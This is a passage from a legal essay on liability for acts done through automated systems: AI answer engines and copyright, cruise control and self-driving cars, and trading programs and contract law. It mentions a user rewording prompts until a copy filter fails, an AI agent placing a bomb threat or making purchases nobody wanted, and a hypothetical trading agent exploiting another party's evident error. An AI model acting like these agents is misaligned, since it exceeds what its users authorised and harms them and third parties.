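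Perplexity also differs from Cablevision in how sources are chosen. In its brief against CNN, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026), Perplexity argues that it would not matter even if it selected the sources itself, because choosing the channels did not make Cablevision the copier. But Cablevision chose its channels before the customer picked a program, so a person made the final choice of which work the system copied. Perplexity's software selects pages after the user enters a prompt, so no person chooses the particular work unless the prompt names a source, as some do.

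A video recorder either carries out a command or malfunctions. Judge Walker relied on this in *Cablevision* when he described a system that "automatically obeys commands". A language model given an article, by contrast, might quote it, paraphrase it or get it wrong. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers in the Cohere case alleged that when the company's software could not retrieve outside sources, a request for a specific article often produced a fabricated one. If so, the same prompt yields a copy or a fake depending on how the company has set up the system.

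Perplexity says that it did not design its engine to reproduce sources verbatim. This may help to show that it meant no harm, but intent is irrelevant to direct infringement, and on causation the point counts against the company. If a user asks for a summary and gets the article, the system has not done what she asked. Something else, probably a feature of the software or the model, determined that she would get the author's wording. To show that no employee steps in after the prompt, Perplexity quotes CNN's statement that the output depends on the model's size, architecture and training, and on the diversity of its training data. But users don't control any of those things.

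Nate Garhart, an intellectual property lawyer, thinks the defense will probably fail at this stage because of choices like these. Garhart (2026) argues in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that a company that builds a machine to collect, index and reproduce text has made many volitional choices, even if it made them before anyone typed a query. He may be underestimating how much *Polyvore* helps the defense, because a judge who agreed with Walker that designing the Clipper was not volitional conduct could say the same of designing an answer engine. The publishers would do better to rely on what Walker said about the extra copies that no user had requested.

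Britannica's argument about an integrated system has a similar weakness. *Cablevision* dealt with the temporary buffers and the customers' recordings separately. The company did the buffering, but that did not mean it made the recordings. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) also considers each stage separately, because treating everything from training to output as a single process confuses the analysis. If Perplexity unlawfully copied an article into its index, the publishers can sue over that copy. It does not follow that Perplexity also made the copy on the user's screen, though the earlier copying would at least be relevant under a proximate-cause test.

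If the user makes the copy, as Perplexity's theory holds, then a user who asks an innocent question and receives a paragraph of protected text has prima facie infringed copyright, because liability for direct infringement is strict. She could not have known this would happen, and she may not be able to tell afterwards that it did. Fair use would often protect her, and newspapers are unlikely to sue their own readers. But it would be odd to treat her as the copier when she is the one party who cannot see what the system is copying.

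### What is left after Cox v. Sony

If Perplexity did not make the copies, the publishers have to rely on secondary liability. Until March 2026, federal courts in New York found contributory infringement where a defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In December 2025, Judge Stein applied this test and let Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, pursue a claim against OpenAI over infringement by ChatGPT's users. The lawyer Barry Sookman explains that it was enough for Ziff Davis to point to widely publicized cases and give examples of its own, without showing that OpenAI knew of specific infringements.

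The Supreme Court ended that approach in *Cox*. The music companies had repeatedly notified Cox about subscribers who shared songs illegally, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court found Cox not liable, because a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". Knowing that some customers will infringe, or failing to stop them, is not enough.

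A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either inducement or a service tailored to infringement. The Court's example of inducement was Grokster, a file-sharing company that promoted its software as a tool for infringing copyright. A service counts as tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, so an internet connection, which has many, does not qualify.

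So does an answer engine, which leaves the newspapers to argue inducement. Their main evidence is an old Perplexity slogan, "Skip the links". Perplexity says this only promises to save people the work of reading the sources. At worst, the slogan encourages people not to visit the Times's website, which would hurt the Times but is not infringement. Other AI companies are making similar use of the ruling. In July 2026 the image-generation company Midjourney relied on precedent of this kind against Disney and Warner Bros., according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

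The newspapers also claim vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. That claim requires a direct financial interest in infringement, and in its CNN brief Perplexity denies having one. It says its income depends on the number and complexity of the questions people ask, not on whether an answer contains protected text. The publishers can reply that infringement may also draw customers. If people pay for Perplexity because its answers replace paywalled articles, its interest looks direct enough. Whether they do is a question of fact, and vicarious liability is probably the publishers' best secondary claim.

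Any secondary claim also requires a direct infringer, and the newspapers' test prompts may not show one. If Perplexity is right that the user makes the copy and that the newspapers' lawyers were the users, then in every example the newspapers describe, the copyright owner copied its own article. That is not infringement, so Perplexity could not be secondarily liable for those copies.

This is why the direct claim matters more now that the fallback, contributory liability, is narrower. Shortly after *Cox*, the law professor Guy Rub, whom Copyhype quotes, predicted that plaintiffs might "lean more heavily on direct liability". A defender of Perplexity could object that the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on purpose, and that a lower court should not use direct liability to restore what the Court took away. The objection is persuasive for a company like Cox, which supplied a connection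 and had no part in choosing or composing what went through it. But Perplexity's software finds the articles and writes the answers, so a court could hold Perplexity directly liable without reopening whether an internet provider is liable for what its subscribers do.

Before *Cox*, a judge who was unsure about volition could dismiss a direct claim knowing that the secondary claims would probably survive. Garhart described the stakes that way on March 19, 2026, when knowledge and a material contribution could still support a contributory claim. The Supreme Court decided *Cox* six days later. A judge who accepts Perplexity's argument now may be ending the whole dispute over the answers.

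### What a jury would have to decide

Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a jury instruction for cases like these. He traces the volitional conduct doctrine to the need to limit an earlier rule, under which even a temporary copy in a computer's memory counts as a copy. Without some limit, anyone whose machine handled a file would have infringed. Courts then developed the limit into a form of proximate cause. Goranin wants to keep it as one part of the analysis, alongside fair use and secondary liability, without requiring it to decide a case by itself. He also considers how a developer's precautions might count.

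A developer's precautions would not matter under the button test, since somebody typed the prompt either way. They could matter a good deal under a proximate-cause test. If a developer adds a filter that blocks long quotations, and a user spends an hour rewording her request until the filter fails, her persistence begins to look like an intervening cause, because she acted independently and in a way that the developer had tried to prevent. If the developer has no filter and a simple question brings up half an article, anyone would have expected the system to produce the copy.

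A jury could consider the filter as evidence of who brought the copy about. If the jury decided that the developer had, the developer's good intentions would not excuse it. Judge Walker's objection in *Polyvore*, that carelessness is irrelevant to this tort, applies here too, so a careful developer can still infringe. A filter that works also carries some risk for the developer, because it shows that the company can control its output, which is one of the two things a vicarious claim requires.

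GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, sued the music generator Suno in a German court, and Suno said that GEMA had provoked the outputs it submitted as evidence. Conventus Law reports that the court counted a prompt as steering only if it used evaluative or suggestive language to push the model toward a particular result. Repeating the same prompt did not qualify. The court was deciding whether the melodies had come from the model, which is slightly different from the question American courts ask. In an earlier case, the same court had gone further and held that OpenAI, rather than the user, was responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts.

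An American jury could similarly distinguish "Provide the contents of this article," which steers the system toward a copy, from "How many bedrooms are in the White House?" Requests for a detailed summary would be harder to classify, since a summary can be lawful or infringing depending on how much of the original wording it keeps, and the user leaves that choice to the software.

### Copying without creating

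Copyright officials and courts also have to decide who created what an AI system produces. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in 2023 Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* because an author has to be human. An appeals court agreed in 2025, pointing out that the Copyright Act is written for authors who can own property and whose lifespans can determine how long copyright lasts. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

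Thaler had said in his application that the machine made the picture on its own, so the courts did not have to decide when a person who uses such a machine becomes the author. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* notes that Howell deliberately left open how much human input is enough. The Copyright Office has since said that prompts alone are usually not enough, because they give the user too little control over how the system carries them out. A person can still get protection by adding creative work of her own, and the law firm Bilzin Sumberg notes that the Office judges this case by case.

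If Perplexity is also right, a user's prompt is enough to make her liable for copying someone's article but not enough to give her any rights in the answer. That sounds unfair and may look contradictory, since both outcomes depend on what she contributed to the same text.

The best reply is that authorship depends on whether a person supplied original expression, while infringement depends on whether she reproduced someone else's. A person can do either by pressing a button, and a student who photocopies a novel has copied it without creating anything. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. If he had used the same camera to take a picture of someone else's photograph, he would only have been copying it.

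This reply works for the user who asks for the first five paragraphs of an article. She has identified the expression she wants, so she can be responsible for copying it although she wrote none of it. The reply works less well for the user who asked about the White House. The Copyright Office denies authorship to people who write prompts because the system determines how the output expresses their ideas. If that is true of the answer this user received, she did not determine that it would contain the Times's sentences either, so the reason she is not its author also makes it hard to call her the copier.

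Perplexity could answer that strict liability does not depend on control, since the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does after escaping. But in this comparison Perplexity is the keeper, and the user is at most a visitor who called to the animal through the fence.

A work without an author is also a smaller problem for the law than a copy without an infringer. If nobody is the author of Thaler's picture, anyone may use it, and he loses only a monopoly he might have had. A newspaper whose article is copied bears a loss that the statute was supposed to prevent if nobody counts as having made the copy. A court can therefore refuse to treat either the user or the machine as an author and still have good reason to keep looking for someone who made the copy.

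## Driving: from a stuck cruise control to cars without drivers

In *State v. Baker* (1977), Keith Baker appealed to the Court of Appeals of Kansas after he was convicted of driving 77 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He had wanted to show at trial that his cruise control stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he hit the off button and the coast button and tapped the brakes without immediate success. The trial court excluded this evidence and fined him $10.

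Speeding in Kansas was an absolute liability offense, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Baker meant to speed. Baker accepted this but argued that even an absolute liability offense requires a voluntary act, and that the car's acceleration against his efforts was not his act.

The appeals court accepted more of this than the result suggests. It had no doubt that a driver would have a valid defense if the speeding came from something unforeseen that he did not cause and could not prevent. Courts in other states had cleared drivers on similar grounds. In Minnesota a man's brakes had failed without warning at a flashing red light, and in Connecticut a broken spring had left a throttle open. (Ohio's supreme court was less forgiving, and reinstated the conviction of a city bus driver whose brakes had failed, although maintaining them was not his job.)

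But the Kansas judges thought cruise control was different from brakes and a throttle, which are essential to operating a car. They described it as a device "to which the driver has voluntarily delegated partial control". Baker had switched it on, so in their view he had caused the speeding. They also dismissed his argument that he was not the "driver" while the device controlled the speed.

The principle is that a person who voluntarily hands a task to a device is still performing it, and is responsible if the device does it badly. The Kansas court took this largely from *State v. Packin* (1969), a decision of the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Milton Packin had set his cruise control to 50 miles per hour on the day he had it repaired, and a state trooper caught him doing 69. He said the car "took off". The New Jersey court held that he was still driving, and that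 a motorist cannot avoid a legal duty by "delegating a task he normally would perform to a mechanical device".

The Kansas court didn't defend the distinction between brakes and cruise control well enough, since a driver also chooses to rely on his brakes. The New Jersey judges had a good reason to draw it, because Packin only had to touch the brake to slow down, while the driver in Minnesota had no way to correct the failure. That reason applies less well to Baker, who said he did tap the brakes. The Kansas court noted that he stopped when the police told him to, which suggests that he could have slowed down earlier, but he never got the chance to prove otherwise.

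A better reason is that brakes carry out a driver's decision, while cruise control takes over part of the driving. The man in Minnesota was still trying to stop his car himself. Packin had left the speed to the device and, by his own account, had not looked at the speedometer since setting it. If handing over a task also removed responsibility for it, drivers would have a reason to pay less attention.

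*Baker* is a minor precedent, however. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *8-1336* cites it as holding that a defective cruise control is no defense to speeding under a statute that the legislature repealed in 1996. The penalty was $10, and Baker's mental state was irrelevant. A court would find it harder to use the same reasoning to send someone to prison.

### The safety driver

Baker chose to switch on his cruise control himself, whereas Rafaela Vasquez worked for Uber, which had chosen to let software drive. One night in 2018 she was the backup driver in a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the street. According to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine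 that she was moving into the car's path. Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down at the moment of impact.

Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

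Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether the car's driving was her act. The prosecutors may not have needed to show that it was, because watching the road was her job and they could base a negligence charge on her failure to do it. In *Baker*, by contrast, the court held the driver responsible for what the device did. A charge based only on Vasquez's own inattention would have left her a defense if an attentive person could not have prevented the crash either. Under a strict version of the delegation principle, that defense would have been much weaker.

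*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, and points out that the car did not alert her. At 40 miles per hour, the speed Fox News gives, a car covers about 330 feet in 5.6 seconds, so an alert when the system first detected Herzberg might have left time to brake. The delegation principle also seems to apply to Uber at least as well as to Vasquez, because Uber handed the driving to the software and then hired her to supervise it.

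### Dividing the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee owned a Tesla with Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Autopilot was at Level 2, where a person must still supervise everything. In *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes what happened to him on April 25, 2019.

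McGee was driving home to Key Largo on a two-lane rural road, where Autopilot would not go above 45 miles per hour on its own. He pressed the accelerator and brought the car up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no warning and did not brake. It ran through the intersection and pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

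"I was driving," McGee told the police. He later agreed that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on, and *Baker* would support that view. Tesla argued that he was therefore the only proximate cause of the crash. He could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. He had also overridden the speed control, so in Tesla's view he had taken back part of what he had delegated.

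Bloom let the case go to a jury. She held that McGee's responsibility for operating the car did not make him solely responsible for the collision, because an injury can have several proximate causes. There was considerable evidence about Tesla's part in the collision. The owner's manual said to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on elsewhere. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he often regained the use of Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. The plaintiffs' experts said that the design made drivers complacent, and that General Motors already prevented its system from working on unsuitable roads.

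McGee's carelessness did not automatically break the chain of causation, partly because Tesla had a record of him not paying attention and so could have foreseen that he would do it again.

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The verdict against Tesla came to about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages and the rest was Tesla's share of the compensation.

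The jury held Tesla liable for a defect in what it had designed and sold, but McGee, not Tesla, was the driver. The delegation principle stops drivers from avoiding responsibility by blaming the device, but it doesn't relieve the device's maker of responsibility. The court in *Baker* did not have to consider whether the cruise control's manufacturer was also at fault.

A court that looked only at the last person to act, as the Second Circuit did in *ABKCO*, would have struggled to reach this result. Marquette notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. A driver has at least some say in whether to trust the system, but bystanders like Benavides Leon and Angulo have none, which is why a driver's responsibility may not be enough.

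Tesla is still fighting the verdict. In a post-trial motion, it again argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting it. The coalition objects to holding carmakers liable for omitting features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at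 least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was pending in August 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

### Who gets the ticket when nobody is driving

A passenger in a robotaxi has not delegated the driving in Baker's sense. She asked for a ride, as she would ask a taxi driver, and she may not know how to drive. Several American states have therefore decided by statute who counts as the operator.

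States have not agreed on who operates a driverless car. A 2017 Texas statute made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for enforcing traffic laws, whether or not the owner was in the car. Florida's statute treats the driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged. This protects the passenger, but software cannot pay a fine, so a police officer still needs to find a person or company behind it. California defines the operator as whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. This rule is close to *Baker* and works well for someone who sends her own car to park itself. It is less clear who engages the technology in a robotaxi, where a passenger requests the trip and a company runs the fleet.

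Even with this definition, San Francisco's police department was unsure whether it could cite a driverless car for a moving violation, and whom it should cite, as the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024) noted in April 2024. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket (AutoSpies, 2026).

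An early draft of the California bill would have sent the citation to the manufacturer whenever the automated system was driving, even with a person in the driver's seat. The manufacturer would have had 60 days after a conviction to fix the fault. The legislature passed a weaker version. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must pass on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer flags a clear danger of injury. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute it.

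The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that these notices, which news reports have called tickets, carry no specified penalty. A robotaxi company therefore owes nothing merely for receiving one, whereas Baker owed $10 when his cruise control stuck. The police do not have to send the department a copy of the notice, so the system relies largely on the company to submit evidence against itself.

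Ordinary traffic penalties would be hard to adapt to driverless fleets. A person who collects enough points loses her license. But Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so its fleet covered more miles in an average month than most people drive in a lifetime. A points limit designed for one person could take even a careful fleet off the road.

The department's real power comes from the permits that companies need to operate. Until April 2026 its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. After a series of incidents in August 2023, including a collision with a fire truck, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. That October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The department revoked Cruise's permit after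 claims that the company had stopped its video of the crash before the dragging. Since April 2026 the department can also take smaller steps, such as limiting a fleet's size, area or hours, or requiring a person in the car.

California therefore makes the manufacturer answer to a regulator without deciding that the manufacturer made the U-turn. The statute refers to a violation "by an autonomous vehicle".

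### Britain's answer

Britain has gone further in separating the person in the vehicle from criminal responsibility for how it drives. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to take control while an authorized self-driving feature is driving. The user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

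She still counts as the driver for other purposes. The immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no license. She is responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it there. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that it drives where it should not.

The Act's rule is the opposite of *Baker*'s on the central point. The Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver, but this does not make her the cause of anything the vehicle did that she did not in fact bring about. The rule would not help Baker himself, because it applies only to features that the government has already decided can drive safely without a person watching them, and cruise control is not a self-driving feature.

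She can become responsible for the driving again without doing anything. If the car issues a "transition demand" for her to take over, she has a set period to respond. Once that period ends, she generally loses the immunity even if she has ignored the demand, unless the car then breaches certain requirements of its authorization. This is more precise than the arrangement Vasquez worked under, because the Act specifies when the person becomes responsible and requires the car to alert her first.

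The company that puts a vehicle forward for approval, which may be the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, this company must make sure that the vehicle keeps meeting the test for self-driving. Vehicles that travel with no user-in-charge also need a licensed operator. People injured in a crash can claim from the insurer under an earlier statute. The government can also order a company that breaks the rules to compensate road users, even for "annoyance", according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

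A self-driving car that runs a red light in Britain may therefore commit a traffic offense for which nobody is guilty. Parliament seems to have accepted this because someone still answers to the regulator and an insurer still pays the victim. The scheme is still unproven, as the government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to a September 2026 summary by Carrilho.

### What driving has that other tasks lack

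Legislatures could write these rules because driving is a single activity that already required a license. A regulator can approve a system for driving before anyone uses it. In Britain, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains, the authorization must specify how to switch the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances it may drive. California similarly requires a company to define where and when its cars can operate. If a car drives somewhere else, the company has broken a condition it knew about in advance.

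The student's AI agent from the first section had no such limits. Nobody had approved it for coping with boring classes or could have listed everything that might involve. Baker also knew he was handing over control of the car's speed, while the student had no particular reason to think that asking for help in class would give the agent the power to phone in a bomb threat.

Traffic law also consists mostly of rules that an observer can apply by watching the car. The officer in San Bruno did not need to know why the Waymo made the U-turn to see that it was illegal. But an AI agent with a web browser could break almost any law, and whether it has broken one may depend on a contract it never read or on what its user meant.

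The license plate also leads an officer to a registered owner and, for a robotaxi, to the company that holds the permit. This helps even when it is unclear who made a decision. California's new rules allow "remote assistants", people outside the car who can give it advice or revised goals when it gets stuck. They do not count as driving it. If an assistant's advice leads the car into an illegal turn while the automated system is engaged, an officer can address the notice to the manufacturer without working out whether the turn came from the assistant or the software.

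## Contracts and statements made by software

A trade on an electronic exchange has parties even when no person directs it, because every account belongs to someone. Courts have therefore had little difficulty holding people to contracts that their software makes. Cases are harder when the law also depends on what a party knew, since nobody may have been thinking about the deal when it happened.

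### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was, as far as the judges knew, the first case to apply the law of mistake to a contract between two trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program looked up prices on other exchanges and placed orders to match. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that it made about 98% of the market-making trades on its platform.

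B2C2, an English company, also made markets on the platform, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software took the 20 best orders from the exchange's order book, the list of open offers, and calculated its own prices from them. It would have stopped working if the book was empty, so Boonen had it fall back on a "deep price" that he chose. He first picked a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally to 10. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

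On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported this was off. Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran out.

Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and a Mr. Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. On April 19 the nearly empty order book distorted the platform's calculation of what they owed, and the platform began closing their positions by buying ether at the best price available. B2C2 soon had the cheapest ether on offer. In 13 trades, it sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for more than 3,092 bitcoin. The platform did not check whether customers could pay, and Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin.

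At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine canceled the trades that day, although it had told customers in its terms that a filled order was irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

### What the programmer knew

The judges had no doubt that the two sides had made contracts, even though neither had known that a trade would take place or at what price. Courts had accepted something similar for decades. In an English case about a parking garage, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money. The mental process that the Australian judges found missing from the tax office's letter was also missing from these trades, but its absence did not prevent the two sides from making contracts.

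Quoine's main defense was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party did not know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other party knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades on the night they were made.

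Taken literally, this would protect everyone who trades by computer, because a person who is asleep cannot notice an error. Low and Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, thought that could not be right. But they also thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as having known about a mistake that somebody else would make later.

Four of the five judges nevertheless looked to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority reasoned that its output could be traced back to the person who wrote the program. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the deep price, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He did not need to have foreseen this particular mistake, as long as he knew of the type of mistake.

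The relevant period runs from the programming to the moment of the contract. If a programmer learns of a fault after writing the program and leaves it running to profit from the fault, a court can take that into account.

Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had accepted that he included the deep price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something very unusual happened. Boonen thought such trades were unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might come about. The majority added that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". It also held that Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the platform would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The platform's failure was Quoine's, not B2C2's, so Quoine had no right to cancel the trades.

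### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the Singapore court, would have let the cancellation stand. He agreed that the contracts were not void, because the mistake did not concern a term, but he thought a court could set them aside under the more flexible rules of equity. He asked what B2C2's state of mind would have been if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they occurred. The email at 6:15 showed what it would have been, and any human trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

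Mance thought certainty in contracts was important but "not everything". He would have limited the remedy to cases where both sides recognize a fundamental mistake as soon as they see the trade, nobody has suffered any detriment, no outsider has acquired an interest, and the mistake is easy to put right.

The majority had rejected a similar argument from Quoine, calling it "wholly artificial" to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The parties had chosen to trade in a way that let neither check a deal before it was made, and they had not bargained for a right to review the results. Mance's conditions may also be harder to meet than he suggested. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance put this aside because no one had argued that it prevented cancellation.

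The majority's result is defensible on these facts. Quoine caused the breakdown, and it could have included a contract term letting it cancel trades at absurd prices. It had posted such a term on its website, but the judges unanimously held that the term never became part of the agreement. The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to other kinds of software.

### When nobody chose the price

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". According to a *Solicitors Journal* overview of liability for AI agents, the case concerned deterministic software and did not directly address AI agents.

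But determinism may be the wrong place to draw the line. The court did not distinguish between a program that gives the same output for the same input and one that does only what its programmer told it to do. Boonen's program did both. A language model can in principle be set to always pick the likeliest next word, so that it gives the same answer to the same prompt, but its developer still could not have predicted what price it would ask for ether. The majority could learn something from Boonen's state of mind because he had chosen the number 10, whether or not his program would repeat it.

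Suppose B2C2 had instead used an AI agent and told it only to trade profitably. The agent detects that the order book is empty and that another program is buying at any price, so it raises its own price to 10 bitcoin. Neither Boonen nor the developer of the agent's general-purpose model ever considered such a trade. If a court looks only for a programmer who had it in mind, it will not find one. The contract then stands, and B2C2 keeps a profit that it might have lost if Boonen had written the same tactic into the code. Low and Mik objected to this immunity.

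A court could close part of this gap by relying on the majority's reference to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm". That wording would cover a trader who watches the agent exploit a fault and lets it continue, but people use agents so that they do not have to watch. A court could also say that anyone who tells an agent to maximize profit should know that it may exploit other people's errors, which might amount to constructive knowledge. It would be harder to call the instruction unconscionable, since every trader wants to make a profit.

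A court could instead examine the AI agent's records. If the agent recorded that the seller's price looked like an error and then ordered as much as possible, it seems artificial to say that nobody on the buyer's side had noticed. Agency law often treats an employer as knowing what its employee knows. But software is not a legal agent, so a court would have to extend that rule. The records also may not accurately show why the AI agent placed the order.

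Mance's test avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on what anyone was thinking when they wrote or trained the program. A court can ask what an honest trader would have thought of the deal, whether the price came from a fixed rule or a language model. It is probably the better test for AI agents, although it would create some uncertainty for automated traders, who may have good reasons for trades that look strange to a person.

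### Statutes that bind people to machine-made contracts

More than 20 years ago, legislatures dealt with the simpler question of whether a contract needs a human to make it. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" was involved in making it. The act defines that term to include programs that initiate an action without human review, so the definition seems broad enough to cover AI agents.

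The definition came from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every American state has since adopted. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the resulting terms. The drafters explained in their official comment that they had assumed programs could work only within preset instructions. But they thought it conceivable that, while the act was still in use, artificial intelligence would produce programs that could learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If so, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition to include such programs.

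A person can make a contract through an electronic agent, but that doesn't settle who is a party to it. E-SIGN protects the contract only "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable. The uniform act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which is somewhat circular. The official comment is more helpful. Like DeMott, it treats the program as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results, on the ground that a tool has no volition of its own.

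That reason is less convincing for the autonomous programs that the same drafters anticipated, but other reasons can support the conclusion. A person who uses an agent to buy things benefits from the good purchases, and a seller has no practical way to find out whether the buyer intended each one.

The most recent model statute attributes contracts regardless of the kind of tool used. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 and published it with a guide the following year. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. The model law applies to any computer system that can carry out actions without a person having to review them or intervene, and it states that such a system may be non-deterministic. The distinction the Singapore majority relied on therefore does not affect whether the model law applies.

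Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Unlike E-SIGN, which names no one, Article 7 names the user, but it may be unclear who that is. When a shopper gives a task to an agent that a company hosts and controls, both use it in some sense. The words "for that purpose" point to the shopper, since the purchase is hers.

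Article 8, which countries can leave out, covers unexpected actions by a system. The other party cannot rely on such an action if the person to whom the law attributes it could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the person did not expect it.

The user who asked for cheesecake supplies and got a plane ticket to Japan could hardly have expected that, but the airline received an ordinary booking and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 would not help her, and under Article 7 the purchase counts as hers. If the agent had ordered 4,000 cheesecake pans for a home address, the seller might well have had reason to suspect a problem, and she could probably refuse to pay. Under this rule, the user bears the loss unless the other party could have noticed the error. This seems reasonable, because the user chose the agent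 and may be able to limit what it can spend.

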